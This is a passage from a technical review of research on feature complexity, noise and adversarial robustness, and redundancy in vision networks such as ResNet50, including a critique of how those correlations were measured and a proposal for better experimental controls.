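| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

Averaging ten copies of a feature cuts the error variance by 90% if the copies' errors are independent, but by only 9% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, adding more copies can't reduce the variance below 90% of a single copy's variance.

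The correlation $\rho$ is likely to be high in ResNet50, because all the randomness in the noise test enters through the pixels. Two neurons that compute exactly the same function of the image make the same errors, so their $\rho$ is 1. The second neuron can fully replace the first if the first is masked, but it does nothing to reduce the effect of noise. Copies reduce that effect only if they use different evidence, such as different regions of the image or different early filters.

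Researchers could use the noise test to settle how much this matters. Its 100 noisy versions of each image give 100 activations for every neuron, from which they could compute $\rho$ for the neurons that carry the same feature. If $\rho$ were close to 1, having fewer copies would explain very little of why complex features are fragile, and the two trends would need separate explanations or a common cause. For instance, a sky feature might be stable because it averages over a large area of the image, regardless of how many neurons carry the result.

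Taking up less variance could make a feature fragile in another way. Lampinen and colleagues pushed the last hidden layer's activations along each feature's direction until the network's answer changed. The hard feature needed a much smaller push than the easy one, and they suggest this might affect how well each withstands perturbations. But they pushed the activations directly, and noise in the input might disturb the easy feature's direction more. The smaller push is evidence that the hard feature is more fragile only if noise disturbs both directions by similar amounts.

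Extra copies can even make a classifier more fragile. Addepalli and colleagues analysed a classifier that receives $d$ copies of a simple feature and one copy of a complex one, both equally informative. They assumed training finds the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Each input then gets a weight of $2/(d+1)$, so the $d$ copies of the simple feature have a total weight of $2d/(d+1)$.

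With one copy of the simple feature, the simple and complex features each have a weight of 1. With nine copies, the simple feature has a total weight of 1.8 and the complex one only 0.2. Suppose an example has a value of 1 on both features, for a score of 2, and a change of background flips the simple feature to −1. The score falls to 0 with one copy, which is a tie, but to −1.6 with nine, so the classifier misclassifies the example by a wide margin.

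The digit network behaved much like this. Its accuracy was 99.9% on images like those in training but 59.1% when the background colours were random. Retraining only the last layer, with a penalty that favoured using all the features, raised accuracy on the random colours to 64.9%. The neurons did not change, including all 26 for colour, so the improvement came entirely from how the last layer weighted them.

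## Simple features that break easily

The average brightness of a photograph and the brightness of its top-left pixel are equally simple features, since both are weighted sums of the pixel values. But they respond very differently to noise. Take a greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and add independent noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (the strongest level in the ResNet50 test). The top-left pixel then has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the average, most of the noise cancels out, which leaves a standard deviation of only

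$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{224 \times 224}} = \frac{0.5}{224} \approx 0.002.$$

The average is 224 times as steady as the single pixel because it pools over 50,176 pixels. Simplicity can't explain the difference, because the two features are equally simple.

In ResNet50, simpler features may also pool over more of the image. Sky and grass often fill much of a photograph, while a whisker covers only a thin line of pixels. The trend that Fel and colleagues reported could therefore partly reflect how much of the image each feature uses.

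Pooling doesn't guarantee robustness either. A feature could divide the pixels like the squares of a chessboard and subtract the average brightness of the black squares from that of the white ones. The same noise gives this difference a standard deviation of about 0.004. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the difference may vary little from one photograph to another. If it varied by only 0.001, the noise would hide that variation.

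Attacks change the comparison again. An attacker may be limited in the overall size of the change to the image (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) or in the change to each pixel. The table shows the typical effect of noise and the largest effect of each attack.

| Feature | Noise, σ = 0.5 | Attack with an overall size of 0.5 | Attack of up to 0.5 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
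| Average brightness | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| One pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Research on attacks often limits how much each pixel can change. Under this limit, the attacker can raise every pixel by the full amount, so pooling gives no protection.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

A simple feature can also make a classifier fragile if the network ignores all other features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label equally well but differ in complexity. They define complexity as the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs.

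In one dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers, any one of which perfectly predicts the label. For the first number, a single cut-off separates the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cut-offs.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. They measured the effect with AUC, which is 1 when the network ranks the two classes perfectly and about 0.5 when it guesses. Randomising the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while randomising all the complex ones left it at 1.00. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was absent.

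The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. A ResNet50 and three other networks used only the digit, although one of the designs distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another experiment, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy. Small networks still relied on it and stayed at about 95%, even though each complex feature would have allowed 100%.

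This preference makes networks easier to attack because it gives them a small margin, which is the distance from an example to the decision boundary. Suppose that reversing any one of 50 features takes a push of size 1. If the network uses one feature, a push of size 1 changes its answer. If its answer depends on a majority of all 50, the attacker must reverse 25 of them just to reach a tie, and 25 pushes in perpendicular directions have a combined size of √25, or 5. When Shah and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would fool a network on many examples, 99.6% of it fell on the simple feature in the 50-number dataset, and 99.3% fell on the digit in the images.

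The simple feature in this vote is no more fragile than the others. The network is fragile because it uses no other evidence. But Shah and colleagues also prove that, on a simplified dataset, a network with one hidden layer relies on the simple feature even when that feature's margin is much smaller than that of a complex alternative. In that case the simple feature itself is easier to break, which is a counterexample to a general law that complex features are less robust.

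Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, increased the margin somewhat by making networks combine several simple features, but the networks still ignored the complex ones. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to ordinary datasets. The ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed a much milder preference for simple features. Complex features contributed less on average, but they still contributed.

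### Using more features

If relying on too few features makes a network fragile, adding features should make it more robust. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small network to classify images from its 2,048 outputs.

On a two-class task, the small network depended almost entirely on one direction in the 2,048-dimensional space. The researchers combined pairs of images by taking the component along this direction from the first image and everything else from the second. The network gave these combinations the first image's label 89.9% of the time, close to its normal accuracy of 93.1%. The researchers then removed the direction and trained a second network, which also reached high accuracy, so the rest of the space contained useful information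 that the first network had not used.

Morwani and colleagues then averaged the outputs of the two networks. This pair withstood Gaussian noise much better than a pair trained independently on all the directions. Its networks also had fewer mistakes in common than the independently trained networks, which mostly made the same ones.

However, the researchers added the noise to the ResNet's outputs, not to the pixels. If they drew it independently for each of the 2,048 numbers, as is usual, the noise in perpendicular directions was also independent. Averaging networks that read different directions would then cancel some of the noise almost automatically. Pixel noise passes through the whole ResNet first and may disturb many directions together, just as it may disturb several copies of one feature. The experiment supports using more features, but it doesn't show that complex features are robust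 to image noise.

### When more data favours complex features

The features that a network uses also depend on how much training data it has. In March 2026, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used the theory of data compression to predict when a network would switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of this description for $N$ examples is

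$$\text{total bits} = L + N c,$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule for predicting labels, and $c$ is the average number needed to encode each label once the rule is known. A complex rule has a large $L$, but it is worth using if it predicts well and there are enough examples. The table gives three invented rules for separating water birds from land birds.

| Rule | Bits for the rule, $L$ | Bits per label, $c$ |
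|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 100 | 0.50 |
| Shape of the bird | 2,100 | 0.10 |
| Shape, plus clues to which collection the photograph came from | 10,100 | 0.02 |

The background gives the shortest description for up to 5,000 photographs. Above that, the bird's shape gives the shortest description, until the third rule replaces it at 100,000. The third rule predicts best on the training collections, but its extra clues could mislead the network on photographs from somewhere new. Adding more data can therefore make a network more reliable up to a point and then less reliable.

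Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour gave a simple but unreliable clue, and a pattern in the last column of pixels gave a complex one. To use the pattern, the network had to memorise many random designs that differed between sources of data.

In one set of tests, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape as the data increased. In another, they switched from shape to pattern, and adding more designs delayed the switch. Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, partly because it assumes that each rule uses a completely separate set of features, but the networks switched gradually.

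Both the simple colour and the complex pattern were unreliable, so complexity alone did not determine which feature would fail. Marty and colleagues estimated complexity from how many examples a network needs to learn a rule, a different measure from K. In their experiments, "unreliable" means that a feature's link to the label breaks in new data. They did not test whether image noise changes the feature's value.

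### Robust and non-robust features

The distinction between a feature's value and its link to the label has a history in research on attacks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks succeed because images contain real but fragile clues to their labels. For a task with two classes, let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $f(x)$ be a feature's value, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if its average agreement with the label is positive:

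$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0.$$

It is robust if the agreement stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change $\delta$ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

In the following example, an attacker can shift the value of either feature by 0.3.

| Feature | Agreement without an attack | Agreement under attack | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | Robust |
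| B | 0.2 | −0.1 | Non-robust |

The two values are equally sensitive, but only B is non-robust, because its link to the label was already weak. A score like the one used for ResNet50 measures only how much a value varies, so it would be the same for both.

Ilyas and colleagues supported their argument with two experiments on altered training images. In the first, they used an adversarially trained network to make images that mainly preserved the features it used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks on normal test images fairly well. In the second, they altered each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. The labels looked wrong to people, but a network trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the small alterations must have contained features that also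 help predict the class of real images.

Later work suggests that such clues are only part of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledged that some attacks don't use them, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, because they work poorly for networks that learn without labels.

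In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that the main cause of adversarial examples may be interference between features that share neurons, an arrangement called superposition. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but has not been shown to be necessary. If interference is the cause, an attacker may be able to disturb a simple feature through the features that overlap with it.

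### Are non-robust features simple or complex?

Average brightness is one of the simplest possible features, but it can be non-robust. Suppose every photograph in one class has an average brightness of 0.51 and every photograph in the other has 0.49, so that a cut-off at 0.50 separates them perfectly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel would make an image unrecognisable to most people, but would push the average across the cut-off in fewer than one photograph in 100,000. Yet an attacker could reverse every answer by changing each pixel by just over 0.01, or about three of the 256 brightness levels.

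*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that robustness can require a more complex classifier. Nakkiran constructs tasks in which a simple classifier can be accurate under random noise, but every simple classifier is vulnerable to adversarial attack. Each task has a robust classifier, but it must be more complex, in some cases exponentially so. These examples are theoretical and concern the complexity of a whole classifier, not of one feature.

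There is also evidence that robust features are the simpler ones. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied very wide networks, whose training follows a formula that researchers can solve exactly. The formula splits what the network learns into separate features, each with a number $\lambda$, called its eigenvalue, that determines how quickly the network learns it. After training for time $t$, the network has learned a fraction

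$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

of the feature. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so the network learned them first. Useful but non-robust features tended to come later. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) gives a proof of this pattern for the same kind of network.

If early learning is a sign of simplicity, these results extend the ResNet50 claim from noise to attacks. But the correlation between early learning and K was only about 0.5 in ResNet50, and real networks often depart from the wide-network formula. Tsilivis and Kempe also found that keeping only the robust features of a standard model did not produce a robust classifier.

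Other non-robust features may be small parts of objects. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that a network may respond to a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which predict the class well but are easy to alter. ResNet50's whisker features were among its most complex, so if this is right, some non-robust features have a high K, while others, such as average brightness in the example above, would have a low K.

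*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) reports that classifiers become less robust as their task becomes more complex. For example, a network that tells dogs, cats and planes apart has more decision boundaries than one that only detects dogs, which gives an attacker more ways to change its answer. Complex features could therefore look fragile if networks learn them mainly for difficult tasks, such as telling similar animals apart.

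### Robust networks that rely on backgrounds

Training a network to resist attacks can make it depend more on backgrounds, which are often simple features such as grass and water. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with standard ones on images of ImageNet objects placed against new backgrounds. The backgrounds came from other images of the same class or from images of random classes.

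A standard ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class instead of the same class, and one adversarially trained ResNet50 lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained against attacks with a limit on overall size lost a larger share of their accuracy than the standard networks, as did five of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit.

The background helps a network resist an attacker whose total alteration is limited, because the attacker must divide that alteration between the object and the background. With a per-pixel limit, altering one doesn't reduce how much the attacker can alter the other, so the background helps only if changing it takes a larger alteration than changing the object. Moayeri and colleagues derived this explanation from a simple linear model.

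They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a slight colour tint, a very simple feature unrelated to the object. The tint was mostly red for half the classes and mostly green for the other half. The stronger the link between tint and class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same link.

Adversarially trained networks were less robust to changes of setting. Their accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar damage fell roughly in line with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. It fell further than their ordinary accuracy would predict on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Unlike noise or blur, ObjectNet breaks the usual link between object and background.

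### Do convolutional networks prefer texture?

The best-known evidence that convolutional networks prefer texture to shape comes from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Burgert and colleagues dispute this evidence. In these images, texture often covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over shape. The texture can also carry traces of colour and local shape.

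Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A 3-by-3 grid mostly disrupts an object's overall layout, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up its parts. They smoothed the image to weaken texture and converted it to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows the share of normal accuracy that two ResNet50s and 20 human participants kept.

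| Weakened cue | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| Overall shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |

The basic ResNet50 depended most on local shape, but the tests did not weaken each cue equally. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, this kind of smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges. The comparison therefore makes a strong preference for texture less likely, but it can't rank the cues precisely.

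In the study by Fel and colleagues, ResNet50's more complex features included local shapes, such as ears and curves. The basic network's reliance on them suggests that complex features can be essential to its accuracy despite simplicity bias, even if they contribute less on average to class scores. The improvement with modern training also shows that networks of the same design can rely on different cues. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

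### Which form of the claim survives

The values of complex features tend to be less robust to random pixel noise, though the direct evidence comes from one ResNet50. Features that pool over more of the image might explain part of this trend. The evidence on adversarial attacks is mixed. Tsilivis and Kempe found that features learned early were usually more robust, but simple features can fail under attacks even when they withstand heavy random noise.

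The claim does not cover how reliably a feature predicts the label. Sky, a simple feature, may hardly change in value when noise is added to a photograph. But if a network has seen airliners mostly in flight, it will treat sky as evidence for "airliner", and that evidence is missing when the plane is in a hangar. A whisker feature may change more under the same noise, but a cat has whiskers wherever it is photographed.

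## Whether the correlations come from the way they were measured

The robustness claim relies on two scores, K and the sensitivity score, that are computed from the same feature values. Anything that alters those values, such as their units or the way the solver chooses them, can move both scores together and produce a correlation unrelated to how the network works. How often a feature occurs also affects its values, and frequency could explain both the robustness and redundancy claims even if the measurements are sound.

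### Scale

K is one minus the average of $\mathrm{Var}(z)\,R^2$ across layers, so it depends on both how well probes predict a feature and how much the feature's value varies.

| Feature | Variance | Average $R^2$ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

Probes read A far better than B, yet A gets the higher complexity score.

The variance itself depends on an arbitrary choice of how to divide scale between a feature's value and its direction. A feature adds its value times its direction to the activations, and $z\,d = (z/2)(2d)$. Halving every value and doubling the direction's length therefore leaves the rebuilt activations unchanged but cuts the variance to a quarter. For a feature with a variance of 1 and an average $R^2$ of 0.6, K would rise from 0.40 to 0.85. Its sensitivity score would also fall to a quarter, so the feature would look more complex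 and more robust even though the network had not changed.

This shows which way scale would push the result if the researchers left the features in raw units. Let $c$ be the variance that noise causes, as a share of the feature's variance across clean images, and let $\overline{R^2}$ be the average over layers. Then

$$\mathrm{Sensitivity} = c\,\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{c}{\overline{R^2}}\,(1 - K).$$

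If features differed only in scale, $c$ and $\overline{R^2}$ would be the same for all of them, and sensitivity would fall in a straight line as K rose. Fel and colleagues found that it rose. So in raw units, differences in scale work against their finding and may have hidden part of the trend.

Dividing each feature's values by their standard deviation across clean images removes this bias. K becomes one minus the average $R^2$, and sensitivity becomes $c$. But standardising features this way can magnify the noise in rare ones. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 in some photographs and 0 in the rest, and noise gives the value a variance of 0.01, either in every photograph or only in those that contain the feature.

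| Photographs with the feature | Clean variance | Standardised sensitivity, noise in every photograph | Standardised sensitivity, noise only where the feature is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 0.010 |

Standardising makes rare features look less robust only if noise activates them in photographs that don't contain them. Weak noise may seldom do this, because the non-negative solver keeps many absent features at exactly zero, but heavy noise could do it often. If complex features are also rarer, standardising would then bias the result towards the finding that they are less robust.

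Fel and colleagues don't make clear which method they used. They say that variances stay near 1 because the input data are scaled, but that doesn't fix a feature's scale, which also depends on the length of the feature's direction. They don't mention fixing those lengths or standardising the features, and they had not released their code when they submitted the paper. They probably used raw values, judging by their statement that K has no strict bounds, since K could not leave the range from 0 to 1 if the features were standardised.

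Scale matters less for the redundancy score, because multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change its CKA. Scale can therefore affect the redundancy trend only through K.

Scale could, however, help produce the finding that complex features contribute less to class scores. For directions of equal length, a feature with larger values tends to have both a lower K and larger contributions. But this is also true of features from the first epoch, where the study found no preference for simpler features, so scale is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

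### Frequency

Rarity can weaken a feature's representation even when complexity is held constant. When Lampinen and colleagues planted features of equal difficulty, the rarer ones explained less of a layer's variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) links this to learning order, because networks tend to learn common features first and to represent features learned early more strongly. Complexity also has a large effect of its own. In the basic experiment with one easy and one hard feature, the easy one explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A study of natural photographs can't separate the two effects unless it measures frequency as well as complexity.

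Fel and colleagues don't compare K with frequency, but they acknowledge that frequency affects importance. If two features each have a weight of 2 for a class and a value of 1 whenever they are present, one that appears in half the photographs has an importance of 1.0, and one that appears in 1% has an importance of 0.02.

Complex features in ResNet50 are probably rarer than simple ones. Grass, waves and trees occur with many kinds of object, while features for birds, dogs or reptiles mostly appear only in their own group of categories. This is an inference from maps of the dictionary, because the study gives no counts.

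Rarity could also raise K by leaving the probes few examples to learn from. The researchers computed K on 20,000 images, or about 20 per category if they sampled evenly. A probe for a feature of one kind of beetle would have about 20 positive examples and thousands of weights to fit. If the researchers tested the probes on separate images, such a feature would have a low $R^2$ and look complex even if its computation were short. If they tested on the same images, overfitting could make the feature look simple.

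If frequency explained the trend, the complex features of this ResNet50 would still be fragile, but a complex feature that appeared in half the training photographs might be as robust as the sky feature. A scale effect, by contrast, could produce the trend even if no feature were fragile.

Some evidence counts against a general link between rarity and unreliability. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) sampled 10,000 dictionary features from a language model and tested whether each one responded to new text similar to the text that normally activates it. The correlation between features' scores on this test and their frequency was only −0.06. However, "sensitivity" there means responding when the feature should, which is a good property, and the test involved no noise. This result therefore makes a frequency effect in ResNet50 only somewhat less likely.

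### When similar directions trade values

Because the solver fits 10,000 feature values to only 2,048 activations, different combinations of directions can sometimes match an image's activations equally well. Suppose the "beagle ear" direction lay exactly halfway between "basset ear" and "foxhound ear". A value of 1 for the beagle ear would produce the same activations as 0.5 for each of the others, so the solver could return either answer.

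Requiring feature values to be non-negative can prevent such ties. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) shows that for some dictionaries, a code (the list of feature values for one image) that uses few enough directions is the only non-negative code that fits. Guaranteeing this for every code with up to $p$ active features requires at least $2p + 1$ measurements. With 2,048 activations, the guarantee could cover codes with at most 1,023 active features, and only if the dictionary is suitable.

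*Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (2012) shows that when the dictionary can't rebuild the activations exactly, the best code is unique if the directions are in general position, which here means that any 2,048 of them are linearly independent. Exact linear dependence is rare among learned directions, but matrix factorisation produces many exact zeros, and three directions that use only the same two neurons are always dependent. It is therefore unclear whether ResNet50's dictionary meets the condition.

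Even a unique code can be unstable. Take two directions of length 1 whose cosine similarity is $c$ (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles), and add noise of variance $s^2$ to the activations along every direction. As long as both features stay active, the variance of each value and the variance of their sum are

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_1) = \mathrm{Var}(z_2) = \frac{s^2}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(z_1 + z_2) = \frac{2s^2}{1 + c}.$$

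The table gives the results for $s^2 = 1$. The last column uses a fixed readout, which takes the same weighted sum of the activations every time instead of solving for the whole code again.

| Cosine similarity | Each value | Sum of the two | Fixed readout of one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.005 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1.0005 | 1.0 |

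When two features' directions have a similarity of 0.999, their individual values fluctuate widely but their sum barely changes, because one rises as the other falls. Directions this close have almost the same weight for every class, so these shifts hardly affect the class score. The values can't fall below zero, which limits how much they can vary. If they sum to about 1, neither can have a variance much above 0.25.

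Unstable coding could produce the reported trend by raising the scores for complexity and sensitivity to noise together. In a two-dimensional map of the dictionary, Fel and colleagues found that features for birds, dogs and reptiles form tight clusters, and that animal features tend to have high complexity scores. If the directions in those clusters are nearly parallel, noise would make their values fluctuate even where the network's activations were steady. The same instability would also make the values harder for a linear probe to predict at any layer, which raises the complexity score, K.

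The algebra of trading values is certain, but its role in ResNet50 is inferred. Maps of this kind distort distances, and the study doesn't report how similar the directions within a cluster are. A cluster can look tight on the map even if its members have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a similarity that would raise the variance by only about half.

Codes can also suppress noise. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) measured how far an image's code moved relative to the size of the change in the image. Codes moved most when the researchers slightly warped the image, less when they replaced it with another image, and least when they added noise. This suggests that re-solving codes doesn't always exaggerate noise. But these codes were computed directly from images, while the noise in the ResNet50 test passed through the whole network before it reached the solver. By then its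 effect may have resembled that of a warped image more than that of independent noise.

In the language-model study, similarity between dictionary directions also barely correlated with reliability (0.06). Again, that test did not involve small disturbances to the same input, where trading should matter most.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

If a dictionary depends on its random initialization, any correlation across its features might too. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how much dictionaries vary between runs for several vision models by training each kind of dictionary four times on the same data. They matched the directions from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. This average, the stability, is 1 when both runs found the same directions.

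The table shows their results for dictionaries of 2,000 directions on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. A TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows only a fixed number of active features per input. The two kinds of matrix factorisation are variants of the method used on ResNet50.

| Method | Stability between runs | Highest similarity between two directions in one dictionary | Variance of activations explained |
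|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.710 | 0.838 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.728 | 89.5% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.925 | 0.999 | 67.4% |
| Convex factorisation | 0.933 | 0.999 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.973 | 89.3% |

The archetypal version keeps each direction close to a weighted average of real activations, which prevents directions from drifting away from the data.

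These results are partly reassuring for the ResNet50 study. Matrix factorisation gave much more repeatable dictionaries than ordinary sparse autoencoders, so a second run would probably have found similar features. But both factorisation methods produced at least one pair of nearly identical directions. By the formula above, a similarity of 0.999 multiplies the noise variance of each value by 500. The highest similarity comes from a single pair, so it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are. Directions that are close together are also easier to match between runs, which may explain some of the high stability.

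Sparse autoencoders on language models vary even more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They recommend treating such a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

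Gerasimov and colleagues connect this instability to frequency. The features that did not reappear in their experiments were mostly rare, and each had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, however, they lay in subspaces that did reappear. For example, two runs could recover the same plane in the activation space but different pairs of directions within it. An unstable feature can therefore reflect something real about the model even though its exact direction varies between runs.

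If this also happens in vision networks, rarity and unstable coding would often affect the same features, so controlling for only one of them could leave much of the problem. Scoring groups of similar directions together would be safer than scoring each direction alone. A correlation between complexity and robustness could hold across dictionaries even if the individual features differed, but Fel and colleagues ran the noise and masking tests on only one dictionary.

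### One network, one layer, one recipe

The large number of features can make the evidence look stronger than it is. With 10,000 independent points, a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant at the 5% level. But all these features come from one training run of one network, so significance across features doesn't show that a second network would give the same result.

Fel and colleagues retested their finding that simple features travel through the residual connections. They used a ready-made ResNet50 from the Keras software library, built a new dictionary from validation images to save computation, and replaced CKA with V-information. The overall trend held, which supports their account of where features form but not the claims about robustness and redundancy.

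The study took all its features from the penultimate layer. If the network uses an edge detector to build other features but doesn't pass it on to that layer, the detector never enters the dictionary. The two trends might look different among features from the middle of the network. The training recipe could matter too, since the same architecture might learn different features under a different recipe.

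Only one small replication of the study seems to exist. In a blog post about the paper, Caren Dib, Jean Paul Saba and Romain Wang trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for five epochs and extracted features by matrix factorisation. Animal features again scored as more complex than those for planes and sky, and complex features were slightly less important. They also measured robustness to noise and correlations between features, but they don't report how either related to complexity. The assumption that features are readable from the layers is also doubtful after only five epochs of training.

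No published study appears to have tested either claim on a transformer or on a self-supervised model (one trained without labels). In the nearest work, Dorszewski and colleagues found that the images that most activate a transformer's neurons generally become more complex with depth. The exception was DINOv2, a self-supervised model, where complexity peaked in the middle layers, fell a little and rose again in the last layer. They did not measure robustness or redundancy, but their result suggests that complexity may not increase with depth in the same way in self-supervised models.

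A wider test could build on existing dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained them on a ResNet50, a newer convolutional network and three transformers, including DINOv2, and released their code. Applying K and the noise test to those dictionaries would take far less work than starting again.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test this better by saving all 2,048 activations for each of the same noisy photographs and computing every feature's value twice, once by solving for the code again and once with a fixed readout. If complex features vary more than simple ones only when the solver runs again, the coding is responsible. If they also vary more under the fixed readout, the activations must be changing.

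The choice of readout affects the measurement. Multiplying the activations by a feature's own direction also picks up every feature with a similar direction, so a "beagle ear" readout would respond to basset ears. A linear probe trained on clean images could separate them better, but it might need large weights of opposite sign, which would amplify noise. A penalty on large weights would limit this. Adding up the values of near-duplicate features is another check, because the sum stays the same when one value falls and another rises by the same amount.

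To remove the effect of scale, complexity should be defined as one minus the average $R^2$, and each feature's variance under noise should be divided by its variance on clean images. Researchers could then compare simple and complex features that occur equally often, have similar clean variance before standardising and cover similar areas of the image. They should also measure how far noise moves each feature from its clean value, which the variance under noise doesn't capture, and use probes instead of CKA to count copies of a feature.

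A quicker but rougher control for frequency is the partial correlation, which estimates the correlation between complexity $K$ and sensitivity $S$ that remains after allowing for rarity $F$:

$$r_{KS \cdot F} = \frac{r_{KS} - r_{KF}\, r_{SF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{KF}^2)(1 - r_{SF}^2)}}.$$

Suppose complexity and sensitivity correlated at 0.4, and rarity correlated at 0.6 with complexity and 0.5 with sensitivity. The partial correlation between complexity and sensitivity, controlling for rarity, would be about 0.14, so most of the apparent link would have come from rarity. The formula assumes linear relationships, so comparing groups of features matched on rarity would be more convincing.

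The full comparison would need several dictionary methods, each run with several random seeds, on several independently trained networks, including transformers and self-supervised models. The strength of the evidence would depend on how often the trend reappears across networks, not on how many features each network contributes.

Natural features will still differ in unmatched ways, so the last step is to plant features of known complexity in the data. Lampinen and colleagues provide a template, since they set each feature's difficulty and frequency themselves. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a synthetic dataset from Boolean functions (rules that turn zeros and ones into a single zero or one). Their design also controls how strongly a feature correlates with the label, which ImageNet does not.

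For a noise test, researchers could add two groups of three small marks to each photograph, with every mark black or white at random. The simple feature is whether most marks in one group are white. The complex feature is whether the number of white marks in the other group is odd. Each feature is present in half the photographs and depends on three marks, and swapping the groups between training runs would balance any effect of position. Researchers would train the network to predict each feature through a separate output, so they wouldn't need to find the features with a dictionary, which can miss planted objects. When Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four known objects, the best single feature from semi-non-negative factorisation of a ResNet's activations detected whether an object was present with an average accuracy of 83%, compared with 96% for the archetypal method.

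Even a perfect observer would find the complex feature harder to report under noise, because changing any one mark reverses the answer. The table shows how often each answer changes when noise makes an observer misread each mark with a given probability.

| Chance of misreading a mark | Most marks are white | Odd number of white marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 24.4% |

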